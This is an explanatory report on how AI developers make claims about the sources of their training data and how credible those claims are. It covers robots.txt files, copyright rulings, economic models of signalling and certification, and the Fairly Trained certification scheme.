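# Certifying Ethical Training Data: How AI Developers Can Show Where Their Data Came From, and Whether Any Scheme Is Credible

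## The promises developers make about training data, and why outsiders cannot check them

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, learn from text, images, sound or video called training data. For the largest models, this includes a good part of the public web, and developers asked few of the people who made that material for permission. Many writers, musicians, photographers and news publishers have sued over this. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits in a single month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*. Some developers respond with sourcing claims, which are public statements about how they obtained their data. A business that wants to avoid being sued over the model it uses and an illustrator who wants a say in how her work is used both have reason to care whether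 these claims are true, but neither can ordinarily find out.

The subject here is how developers obtain content, but people also use "ethical training data" to mean other things. Some mean that the people the data describe, for instance in photographs or medical records, agreed to that use. Others mean that the workers who label images and grade a model's answers are paid decently.

### Where the data come from

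Developers can collect training data with their own crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. They can also download collections that others have gathered. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away copies of billions of web pages, and LAION, a German nonprofit, published an index of about five billion captioned images on the web. A developer that starts from one of these collections may never visit the original sites itself.

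Developers also pay for data. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis expected to earn $75 million in 2024 from licensing its content to AI developers. Anthropic bought printed books and scanned them, which gave it legitimate copies but no author's permission to train on them. Companies also use what their users type and upload, some of which is other people's work. They use synthetic data, generated by another model that may itself have learned from scraped pages. And many developers take an existing model and train it further, so their models are also built on whatever data went into the original.

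Developers also commission data, and commissioned data have sources of their own. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had refused it a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages in reply. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that drafters at LegalEase and a subcontractor made the questions out of thousands of Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. ROSS paid for the memos, but the copying took place at the contractor and subcontractor.

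### Four promises

Most sourcing claims are versions of four promises, and a developer can keep any of them to the letter while its audience believes something false.

A developer may promise, "We do not scrape." Scraping is automated copying from websites, usually without asking the owner. The promise covers only the company's own conduct, but most readers will take it as a description of the data. A developer that trains on Common Crawl can truthfully say this, because Common Crawl did the scraping. So can a developer that builds on another company's model. An exclusion claim, which says that none of the data was scraped by anyone, is stronger and much harder to support.

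*"We respect robots.txt and crawl limits."* A robots.txt file is a notice on a website that asks named crawlers to stay out of some or all pages. This promise covers where a crawler goes and how fast, but not copies of the same work elsewhere. The Indian news agency ANI blocked OpenAI's crawlers in October 2024, then complained that the block achieved little because other outlets republish its stories. A crawler can obey ANI's robots.txt file and still collect ANI's articles from a subscriber's site.

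A developer that promises "We use only licensed data" is saying that the rights holder gave permission, but the rights holder may not be the author. Academic authors often sign their rights over to a publisher, and authors have accused publishers of selling AI licences without consulting them or paying them extra. A model trained only on data from such deals is fully licensed, even though the authors may learn of the deals from the news.

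Some developers promise, "We use only public-domain or openly licensed data." Public-domain works are those that copyright no longer protects, or never did. An open licence is a standing public permission to reuse a work on stated terms. Data that is merely "publicly available" can be viewed by anyone but may be neither public-domain nor openly licensed. Even a careful developer depends on labels that strangers attached. Hollich, in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a talk for the organisation behind the Creative Commons licences, reminds people who adapt someone else's work that they can license only their own contribution. An openly licensed home video may therefore contain a commercial song that the licence doesn't cover, and a developer that relied on the label would have used the song as well. A book can also be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another.

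### Reading a robots.txt file

The file sits at a fixed address on the site, and a well-behaved crawler loads it before anything else. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 10
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line begins the instructions for one crawler, GPTBot. In the second, the site's owner asks GPTBot to avoid every address that begins with a slash, which is the whole site. In the next two lines, the owner asks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, to avoid only the archive. The asterisk begins the instructions for every crawler the owner has not named. Those crawlers should stay out of the drafts folder and wait ten seconds between page requests, a crawl delay that would limit each one to 8,640 pages a day.

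These rules probably don't do what the site's owner wanted. A crawler follows the group of rules that names it and ignores the general group, so CCBot may collect the drafts at any speed. Whatever it collects goes into Common Crawl's public collection, where OpenAI or anyone else can get it despite the ban on GPTBot. OpenAI also runs a page fetcher called ChatGPT-User, which loads a single page when a chatbot user asks for something, and the rules for GPTBot don't apply to it. The crawl delay is even weaker, because it is not part of the formal standard for these files and Google's crawler ignores it.

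Compliance is voluntary. The file does not block access, and site owners have to check their server logs to find out whether crawlers obey it.

### Opt-out, opt-in and the law

Robots.txt is an opt-out device, meaning that a developer may use content unless the owner objects. Under an opt-in rule, the developer would need the owner's agreement first. Opt-out therefore treats an owner who has never heard of CCBot as having consented. Opting out through robots.txt also requires control of the site where the work appears, which a photographer whose pictures run on a newspaper's site does not have, and it comes too late for pages that a crawler has already copied.

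EU law takes the opt-out approach for commercial developers. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits copying of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining unless the owners have reserved their rights (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The British government proposed a similar rule in 2024 and dropped it in March 2026 after an outcry from the creative industries. In the United States the dispute is over fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, so a developer who wins on it was free to copy the work even if the owner had opted out.

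Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice has decided whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, and lower courts have disagreed. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but he did not excuse its pirated copies, and Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. The same month Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little harm to their market, but he warned that the ruling did not clear Meta's other uses. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS's use of Westlaw material was not fair because, in Judge Montgomery-Reeves's words, ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor". Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this is the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. ROSS's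 tool was not generative, so it is arguable whether the ruling extends to chatbots. As of 11 November, a dozen consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft still awaited a fair-use decision, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. According to Hollich, a German court found that OpenAI infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in its model and by reproducing them, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it stores no works. Advocate General Szpunar considers that the EU exception generally permits training, but his opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, as the court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) notes. In July 2026 a Delhi judge refused to restrain OpenAI, treating training as "fair dealing" in an interim order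 reported by Kishor (2026) in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*. ANI has since challenged that order, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

So lawful use of data is not always ethical, or the reverse. Alsup found Anthropic's use of purchased books lawful although no author had agreed to it, and that ruling won't satisfy anyone who thinks ethical use requires consent. A developer that in good faith collects only works labelled as openly licensed can still infringe if some of the labels are wrong. A claim that data were "lawfully obtained" therefore gives creators little to rely on, since it is often a prediction about litigation.

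### Why the finished model does not show its sources

During training, a language model receives a passage with the continuation hidden and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to the real text. It repeats this across all the data. Each document shifts many weights very slightly, and other documents shift the same ones. At the end, the developer has a large file of numbers with no index of sources or record of licences.

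Outsiders can seldom tell from a model's answers what it was trained on. When the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in 2023, they offered ChatGPT's accurate summaries of their books as evidence that it had been trained on them. It may have been, but the summaries could also have come from reviews and reading guides. Hollich promotes better attribution but concedes that people cannot reliably trace individual works to particular responses.

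Sometimes a model reproduces a work nearly word for word, as ChatGPT did with the lyrics in the German case. This is good evidence that the words were in the training data but poor evidence of how they got there, because the lyrics are the same on a licensed site and a pirate one. A model's failure to recite a work does very little to confirm a developer's claim that the work was excluded.

ROSS's search engine is an extreme case because it returned only passages from judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, so customers could use it without ever seeing a headnote. The evidence of copying was in the training memos. An expert for ROSS identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording the memo questions closely resembled. Because the trial judge had the memos, he could check these headnotes himself, and he found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

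Most outsiders are in the position of Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, which alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. Szpunar found nothing to support that assumption and, partly for that reason, advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training. The articles may or may not have been in the data. Google could know, but a developer facing lawsuits and competitors has little incentive to volunteer its list of sources.

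Access to the data would not be enough for an outsider to check a sourcing claim, because a news article looks the same whether the developer paid for it, scraped it or found it in somebody else's collection. The outsider would also need a trustworthy record of where each part came from, and would have to be sure that nothing is missing from either the data or the record.

### Four questions for any scheme

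Certificates, disclosure laws and technical records are all meant to back up what developers say about their training data. Readers can judge how much each one adds by asking four questions.

1. What exactly is claimed? The claim may be about the company's crawler, one data set, or everything that shaped the model, including any earlier model underneath it. "We do not scrape" and "nothing in our data was scraped" are different claims.

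2. Who checks it? Often nobody does. Where there is a certifier, meaning a body independent of the developer that checks the claim and awards a label, it matters who pays the certifier and whether it has ever refused anyone.

3. What can the checker see? Fairly Trained, a nonprofit certifier, reviews documents that the developer submits. A site owner with server logs sees a crawler's visits and nothing of what the company did with the pages afterwards. A judge can order a company to open its files, usually years after the training.

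4. What happens if the claim is false? The developer might lose a label, owe a customer money, pay a fine or face a suit. It might also lose nothing, because nobody finds out, or because the wording was loose enough to be true. A promise with no penalty attached is as easy for a careless developer to make as for a careful one.

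## What economic theory and field experiments say about believing a label

Economists have long studied claims that customers cannot check, usually about goods such as used cars, apples or coffee, and much of their theory applies to training data. A claim about where data came from is credible when a developer would lose more than it gained by lying, and a certifier is credible when its income doesn't depend on pleasing the companies it checks. Two field experiments, one on pollution auditors and one on Fair Trade coffee, test parts of this theory.

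### Qualities that buyers never get to see

A shopper can check the price of coffee before buying it and judge the taste after drinking it, but neither tells her whether the farmer got a fair deal. Economists call goods with such hidden qualities credence goods, a term that *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). Car repairs are a familiar example, because the customer seldom knows whether the old part needed replacing.

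A coffee roaster that lies about taste loses its customers after one cup, but one that lies about its farmers keeps them because they don't notice. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) point out in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* that a firm that has paid for better conduct can advertise it, but competitors can make similar claims without paying for anything.

Sourcing claims are of this type. A company that uses a chatbot for a year learns how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but not where its training data came from.

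*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models what happens to honest sellers when buyers cannot tell good from bad. In the model, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should sell. But only the owner knows a car's quality. Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars on sale have an average quality of 0.5. That is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars better than 0.75 withdraw too, and the average falls again. At any price p, the cars on sale have an average quality of p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so no cars sell.

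The total collapse depends on the numbers Akerlof chose. If buyers valued the cars at more than twice what the owners did, trade would continue. His argument about the cost of dishonesty is more general. He counts both the money that cheated customers lose and the honest business that is lost because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market".

Unlike owners of used cars, developers choose the quality of what they sell. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but only one spent $5 million on licences for its training data. If buyers cannot tell which one did, they will pay both the same, and the developer that bought licences will be $5 million worse off. The cheapest way for it to avoid that loss is to stop buying licences. Buyers would still have plenty of models to choose from, but few or none trained on licensed data.

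### Signals that a cheat cannot afford

Honest sellers can sometimes set themselves apart by doing something that a dishonest seller would not find worthwhile. Michael Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, a degree teaches nothing useful, but studying is harder for less able workers. If the extra pay for graduates makes up for an able worker's effort but not a less able worker's, only able workers will study, and employers can treat a degree as a reliable sign of ability.

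The same condition applies to developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that buyers will pay $3 million more in total to a developer they believe has licensed all its data. Opening its contracts to an outside auditor costs an honest developer $1 million in fees and lost secrecy. It costs a cheat $10 million, because the auditor finds that contracts are missing. Only the honest developer will do it, so buyers can tell the two apart. A $2 million advertising campaign about ethical data costs both developers the same. If buyers believed the advertisements, both would run them, so buyers could not use them to tell which developer was honest. The same is true of a blog post, which costs either developer almost nothing.

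For most sourcing claims, a developer that lies loses money only if somebody later finds out, so its expected loss depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer saves $5 million by scraping work it claims to have licensed, and that exposure would cost it $20 million in damages, refunds and lost customers. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the expected loss is $2 million and cheating is profitable. At 25 percent the expected loss equals the $5 million saved, so only a higher chance would deter a developer that cares only about money. The table varies the figures one at a time.

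| Invented case | Saved by cheating | Cost of exposure | Chance of exposure must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Dearer licences | $15 million | $20 million | 75% |
| Cheaper licences | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Heavier penalty | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Lighter penalty | $5 million | $4 million | No chance is high enough |

A scheme has little influence over how much a developer saves by cheating, since the price of licences depends mostly on what rights holders ask. It has some influence over the cost of exposure, because a contract can oblige the developer to refund its customers or pay a fixed sum if a claim proves false. A certifier that can only withdraw its label has less influence, because the developer loses at most what the label was earning. If the label earns $4 million, a developer that saves $5 million by cheating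 would cheat even if it were sure to lose the label. Schemes have most control over the chance of exposure, through surprise checks, access to company records and protection for employees who report what they know.

The 25 percent figure is also too low in several realistic situations. Exposure often takes years. If it comes after five years, and the developer discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, a $20 million loss is worth about $12.4 million today and the threshold rises to 40 percent. Honest developers may also face false accusations. If an innocent developer has a 10 percent chance of losing $20 million, a cheat's chance of exposure must exceed 35 percent for honesty to be the better choice. A startup with $3 million in the bank can lose only that much, whatever penalty its contracts set.

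### When silence is a bad sign

Many developers publish little about their data. Under certain conditions, economic theory supports reading this as a sign that they have something to hide.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie. If the box has no label, a careful buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples inside could have written "at least three" and charged more. A label reading "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Because buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to write the true number, and does so even without competitors.

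Many sourcing statements look like the vaguer labels. A developer that says it trained on "licensed and publicly available data" might have one small licence and billions of scraped pages. If the developer could easily have proved something better, a buyer should assume its data is that poorly licensed.

The argument works only if someone can check the claim. Grossman's seller cannot lie because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the label. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no third party could readily check. When nobody can check, a seller with an empty box will also write "100 apples", so buyers learn nothing from the label or its absence.

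Buyers also need to know when a seller is holding something back. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyses a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer treats any omission as bad news, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this result takes an extreme assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. Such a statement is harder to verify for training data, because a developer can prove that it holds a licence by showing it, but no number of licences proves that it used nothing else. Silence is therefore least informative, and an unsupported assertion least credible, when the claim is that certain data was excluded.

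Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. That's a sensible way to read a developer's list of ten sources out of several hundred, but only if the reader knows the total. Otherwise, the ten may be all the sources or a small, flattering selection.

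A developer may also stay silent for innocent reasons. Unlike Grossman's seller, who has counted the apples, a developer that downloaded a collection of web pages may not know who owns most of them. Fear of lawsuits and competitors can keep even a developer with mostly clean data quiet. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several qualities and customers disagree about which ones matter, a firm may keep quiet even though disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad. Customers for AI models disagree in this way, since some care about consent and others only about price and performance.

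### Indemnities as warranties

An indemnity is a vendor's promise to pay a customer's legal costs, and usually any damages, if a rights holder sues the customer over the product. On its face, it is a stronger signal than a statement about sourcing, because a lawsuit would cost the vendor money.

Grossman's paper explains how such a promise could work. Buyers cannot easily verify how well a car was built, even after buying it, but anyone can see that it has broken down. If badly built cars break down more often, a warranty against breakdown costs a good manufacturer less than it costs a bad one. Grossman shows that a seller of a good car does best to offer full cover, and that buyers should suspect any seller who offers less. For AI models, the equivalent of a breakdown is a lawsuit against the customer.

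How well this separates vendors depends on how often rights holders sue customers. Suppose a lawsuit costs $2 million, and in a given year rights holders sue one in 1,000 customers of a vendor with licensed data and one in 50 customers of a vendor that scrapes. (All these figures are invented.) Covering a customer costs the first vendor an average of $2,000 a year and the second $40,000. If customers will pay $10,000 extra for the cover, only the vendor with licensed data can afford to offer it. If rights holders instead sue the developers and almost never their customers, so that the chances fall to one in 100,000 and one in 50,000, the cover costs $20 and $40 a year, and both vendors will offer it.

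The second case is closer to what has happened. Rights holders have mostly sued developers, and vendors of both sorts offer indemnities. In 2023, Adobe and Getty Images offered indemnities to business customers for image generators that they said were trained on licensed stock pictures and similar material. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, whose models were trained on data from the open web, also offered them. A buyer therefore could not tell from an indemnity alone which sort of vendor was offering it.

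The terms may be more revealing. A customer comparing two offers can check whether each caps what the vendor will pay, and whether it covers claims about how the vendor gathered its data or only claims about what the model produces. By Grossman's reasoning, a gap in coverage is a reason for suspicion, but he assumes the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller. A customer who asks an image generator for a famous cartoon character can cause a lawsuit that has little to do with the training data. Microsoft's 2023 promise applied only to customers who kept its content filters on, a condition that a vendor with properly sourced data might also want.

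Even generous cover is weak evidence of ethical sourcing. A rich developer that scraped all its data can offer full cover in good faith if it expects to win on fair use. The customer is protected either way and so has less reason to ask where the data came from, while the illustrator whose work is in the data gets nothing from the arrangement.

### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

Grossman's paper also points to third-party checks as the remedy for claims that buyers cannot check themselves. But a certifier has its own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studies a certifier that can learn a product's quality and then chooses how much to tell the public. In a range of settings, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard.

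A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Ten developers have models worth $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million to a buyer who knows the facts, and buyers treat a model without a label as worthless. If the certifier publishes each model's exact worth and charges everyone the same fee, it can earn at most $30 million, by charging $5 million and signing up the six best developers. If it gives all ten the same "pass" instead, buyers value any labelled model at the average, $5.5 million, and every developer will pay almost that much because its model would be worthless without the label. The certifier then earns nearly $55 million while giving buyers almost no information about how the models differ.

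The developer with the $10 million model loses from this because its label is the same as everyone else's. A competing certifier could attract it by offering a more detailed report, and Lizzeri finds that competition can lead to full disclosure. Buyers therefore have reason to care whether certified developers could have chosen another certifier.

Pass-or-fail labels are common outside AI. The economics paper *Coarse Grades* cites Underwriters Laboratory, a product-testing body that awards them and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. A simple label may still serve the public well, since a company with a middling record might stay out of a voluntary scheme that published its score.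 But a buyer who sees a "pass" should find out what the minimum was, because developers that barely met it get the same label as those that far exceeded it.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Fairly Trained, like most certifiers, charges the companies it certifies. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can work and how much better a different one can be.

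Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

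The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for real measurements. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

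For comparison, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter (dust and soot from boiler chimneys), 7 percent of the auditors' readings were over the legal limit, compared with 59 percent in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as legal was 29 percentage points higher for these auditors than in the back-checks.

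Under the new rules that gap shrank by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the change. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

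The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it had no separate comparison group. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who relies on the plant for next year's work has reason to be lenient even if someone checks a few readings, and a higher fee without checks would still allow bribes.

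A certifier of training data could copy much of this design. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the certifier could assign reviewers at random and pay them for accuracy. It could also run back-checks, in which a second reviewer picks licences at random from a developer's list and asks the rights holders whether they signed them. If one licence in ten were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 88 percent of the time.

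Two differences make the Gujarat result hard to repeat with training data. First, the regulator had power over the plants, including the power to cut off their electricity. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also approved the new rules and took part in the research. A developer that dislikes a voluntary certifier's reviewer can leave the scheme. Second, the back-checks worked because the pollution was still there to measure, and a college could put its own instrument in the same chimney. A reviewer who checks licences can catch false entries on a developer's list, but won't find scraped work that was never listed. The design could therefore do a lot to verify that a developer licensed particular works, but much less to verify that it used nothing else.

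### Whether buyers reward a label

Honest developers need some reward for what they spend, and the obvious source is a premium from buyers. People often tell researchers they would pay more for ethical products. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more. But Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3 percent of the retail market at about that time.

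Hainmueller and colleagues ran experiments in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain in 2008 and 2009. The first used two coffees sold loose from bins, both Fair Trade certified. For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins. The other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's brand name, in case any new label would attract customers. Then the stores swapped labels. Sales were about 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label.

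A second experiment raised the price by a dollar a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, held steady when its price went from $11.99 to $12.99, though the estimate is imprecise and the researchers could not rule out a moderate fall. Past sales of unlabeled coffee suggest that an increase of that size would normally have cut sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper blend dropped by 30 percent when its price went from $10.99 to $11.99, and sales of the one remaining $10.99 coffee rose. Some customers behaved as the survey would suggest, and others stopped buying the labeled coffee when its price rose by a dollar.

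The researchers did not test whether shoppers trusted the organisation behind the label or had any reason to. Higher sales show that customers believed the label or liked it, and a well-designed false label might sell just as much coffee. Winning customers with an "ethically trained" badge is therefore no evidence that an AI company's badge is accurate.

Business customers for AI may behave differently from coffee shoppers, since many of them care more about avoiding lawsuits than supporting artists. An indemnity can address their legal risk even if creators never consented. Demand for certification also seemed weak in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), which covers AI certification in general, not training data specifically. After two years of work, its expert group reported a "limited demand signal in the marketplace" and little investment as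 a result. The group included people from firms that sell audits and other assurance services, and it asked governments to help create demand.

Hainmueller and colleagues note that certification can add so little to the retail price of coffee that shops absorb it, and the stores in their study had charged nothing extra for Fair Trade before the experiment. Licences for training data can cost far more. If a label raised a developer's sales by 10 percent, as it did for coffee, and every extra dollar were profit, the developer would need $50 million in existing sales to recover the $5 million for licences in the earlier example. A developer with $30 million in sales would lose $2 million by being honest, unless it risked losses from being caught cheating.

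## Certificates awarded after a review of documents

Ed Newton-Rex resigned as vice president of audio at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in November 2023 because it trained models on copyrighted work without asking the owners. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, he recalls that journalists then wanted to know which companies did ask. He launched the certification program Fairly Trained in January 2024 to answer them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Certification Program Verifies Systems Are ‘Fairly Trained’* (2024) likened its label to those for organic tomatoes and fair-trade cocoa. The labels have a similar purpose, but organic certifiers send inspectors to the farm, while Fairly Trained's reviewers rely on what applicants write.

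### What the rules demand

Any company or product that offers generative AI can apply for the Licensed Model certification. Under the rules in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all the training data must meet one of four conditions:

- A contract provides it explicitly for training, and the party that signed had the right to do so.
- An open licence that suits the use covers it.
- It is in the public domain everywhere in the world.
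- The developer owns it outright.

A magazine's ordinary licence to print a photograph would not meet the first condition, because nobody supplied the photograph for training. A book whose copyright has expired in the United States but not in France would fail the third. Frostbite Orckings, a virtual metal band, fits the fourth because its own team created the input behind all its training material, according to Fairly Trained's list of certified companies.

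At its launch, Fairly Trained also excluded any model that relies on fair use or a similar exception, since that suggests the owners never consented. Judge Alsup's fair use ruling therefore could not qualify a model trained on purchased books, as Anthropic's was.

The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer uses and to any model that generated its synthetic data. In principle, this excludes companies that build on somebody else's scraped data. The rule is hard to meet because the makers of many freely available models disclose little about their data.

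The developer must also have a "robust process" for checking the rights of whoever supplies its data, and another for recording what went into each training run. The first requirement would have mattered to ROSS, which bought its training memos from a contractor. The published rules do not define "robust", so the assessment depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

### What the reviewers see

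An applicant fills in a short online form, then sends a written submission and pays a fee. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. A successful applicant then pays an annual fee, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year. Both fees depend on the applicant's revenue.

| Annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 |
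| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 |
| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 |

Newton-Rex says the questions mainly concern what data the model learned from and how the company makes sure its employees use nothing else. The published process does not mention inspecting the data. "A lot of this is trust-based right now", Newton-Rex told Scientific American in early 2024, adding that his staff did not go into companies' systems. In the mailing-list thread *Music and AI to transform the future of hospitality*, Gonçal Calvo (2024) also described the certificate as resting on declarations, with no technical audit of the training data. Calvo is head of innovation at BMAT, a Barcelona company that sells such audits, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but Newton-Rex's account supports him.

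Newton-Rex thought declarations were good enough for now, because companies that train without licences are "pretty open about it". That was a reasonable argument in early 2024. Stability AI had told the US Copyright Office a few months earlier that its training was fair use, so it could not credibly have applied for a certificate that excludes fair use. The argument is weaker for a developer that licensed nine-tenths of its data, scraped the rest, and has never defended scraping in public. Such a developer would want the certificate, as would a company whose engineers added a scraped data set without telling the person who filled in the form.

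A careful reviewer can still catch some false claims from the documents. A company might name a source that does not sell training licences, or give dates that don't fit. But the reviewer will miss any source the applicant leaves out, which matters because the certificate claims that certain kinds of data were not used.

Fairly Trained's fees would not pay for much more than reading documents. If all 13 companies on the December 2025 roster paid the top rate, their annual fees would total $78,000, which is less than many companies pay one experienced auditor. The companies pay their own checker, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment, although Fairly Trained is a nonprofit and its founder quit a job over the issue.

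Fairly Trained expects certified companies to report any change in their practices that would disqualify them, and will then rescind the certificate. It can also withdraw a certificate without a refund if "new information comes to light". In practice, that information would have to come from the company, a former employee, a journalist or a lawsuit. The published terms include no fine and no payment to the people whose work the company used, so a company that cheated would lose only the fee and the label.

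### A badge for part of a product

An image generator is usually several models joined together. A text encoder turns the user's request into numbers. A second model, often of a type called a U-Net, uses those numbers to shape random noise into a compressed picture, and an autoencoder expands the result to full size. Developers often train the second model themselves and take the other two from elsewhere, so a company that licensed every picture it trained on may still break the rule on outside models.

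Fairly Trained already certified individual models within larger products, and in July 2024 it gave them their own badge. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* requires companies that use the badge to tell users which parts of a product are certified and which are not. The first two recipients were Jen, a music generator, for its audio models, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models. Kits pays the singers behind the voices in its library for each download.

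Certifying only the parts of a product that qualify is more honest than certifying the whole product because one part does. But it makes the badge harder to interpret, because a customer who wants to avoid scraped work has to find the list of uncertified parts and ask where each came from.

### Thirteen names on the roster

Fairly Trained began with nine certified companies. Five more followed in March 2024, including 273 Ventures for its language model KL3M, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. KL3M was an important addition because Newton-Rex had told Scientific American shortly before that he knew of no large language model that could qualify. A later section describes how KL3M was built.

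Jen and Kits AI brought the number of announced companies to 16, but the December 2025 roster had 13 names. Eleven make music or soundscapes, Voicemod changes users' voices, and KL3M is the only language model. None of the companies behind the leading chatbots is on it. Newton-Rex said he had started with small companies because they move faster, and that many of the largest could not meet the standard.

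The scheme seems to have grown little since its first months. According to datalicenses.pages.dev, an unofficial catalogue, the last announcement was on 31 July 2024, and the roster appeared longer than the announced total, so some certificates may have been added or dropped without an announcement. Fairly Trained's home page, *We certify fair training data use in Generative AI*, was still inviting applications in August 2026.

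Three of the 16 announced companies are missing from the December 2025 roster: Jen, Kits AI and Bria, an Israeli company that was the only maker of an image generator among them. The roster gives no reasons, so a customer could not tell whether, for example, Bria let its certificate lapse or Fairly Trained withdrew it. A certifier that published its refusals and withdrawals, with reasons, would give customers much better evidence that its reviews have consequences.

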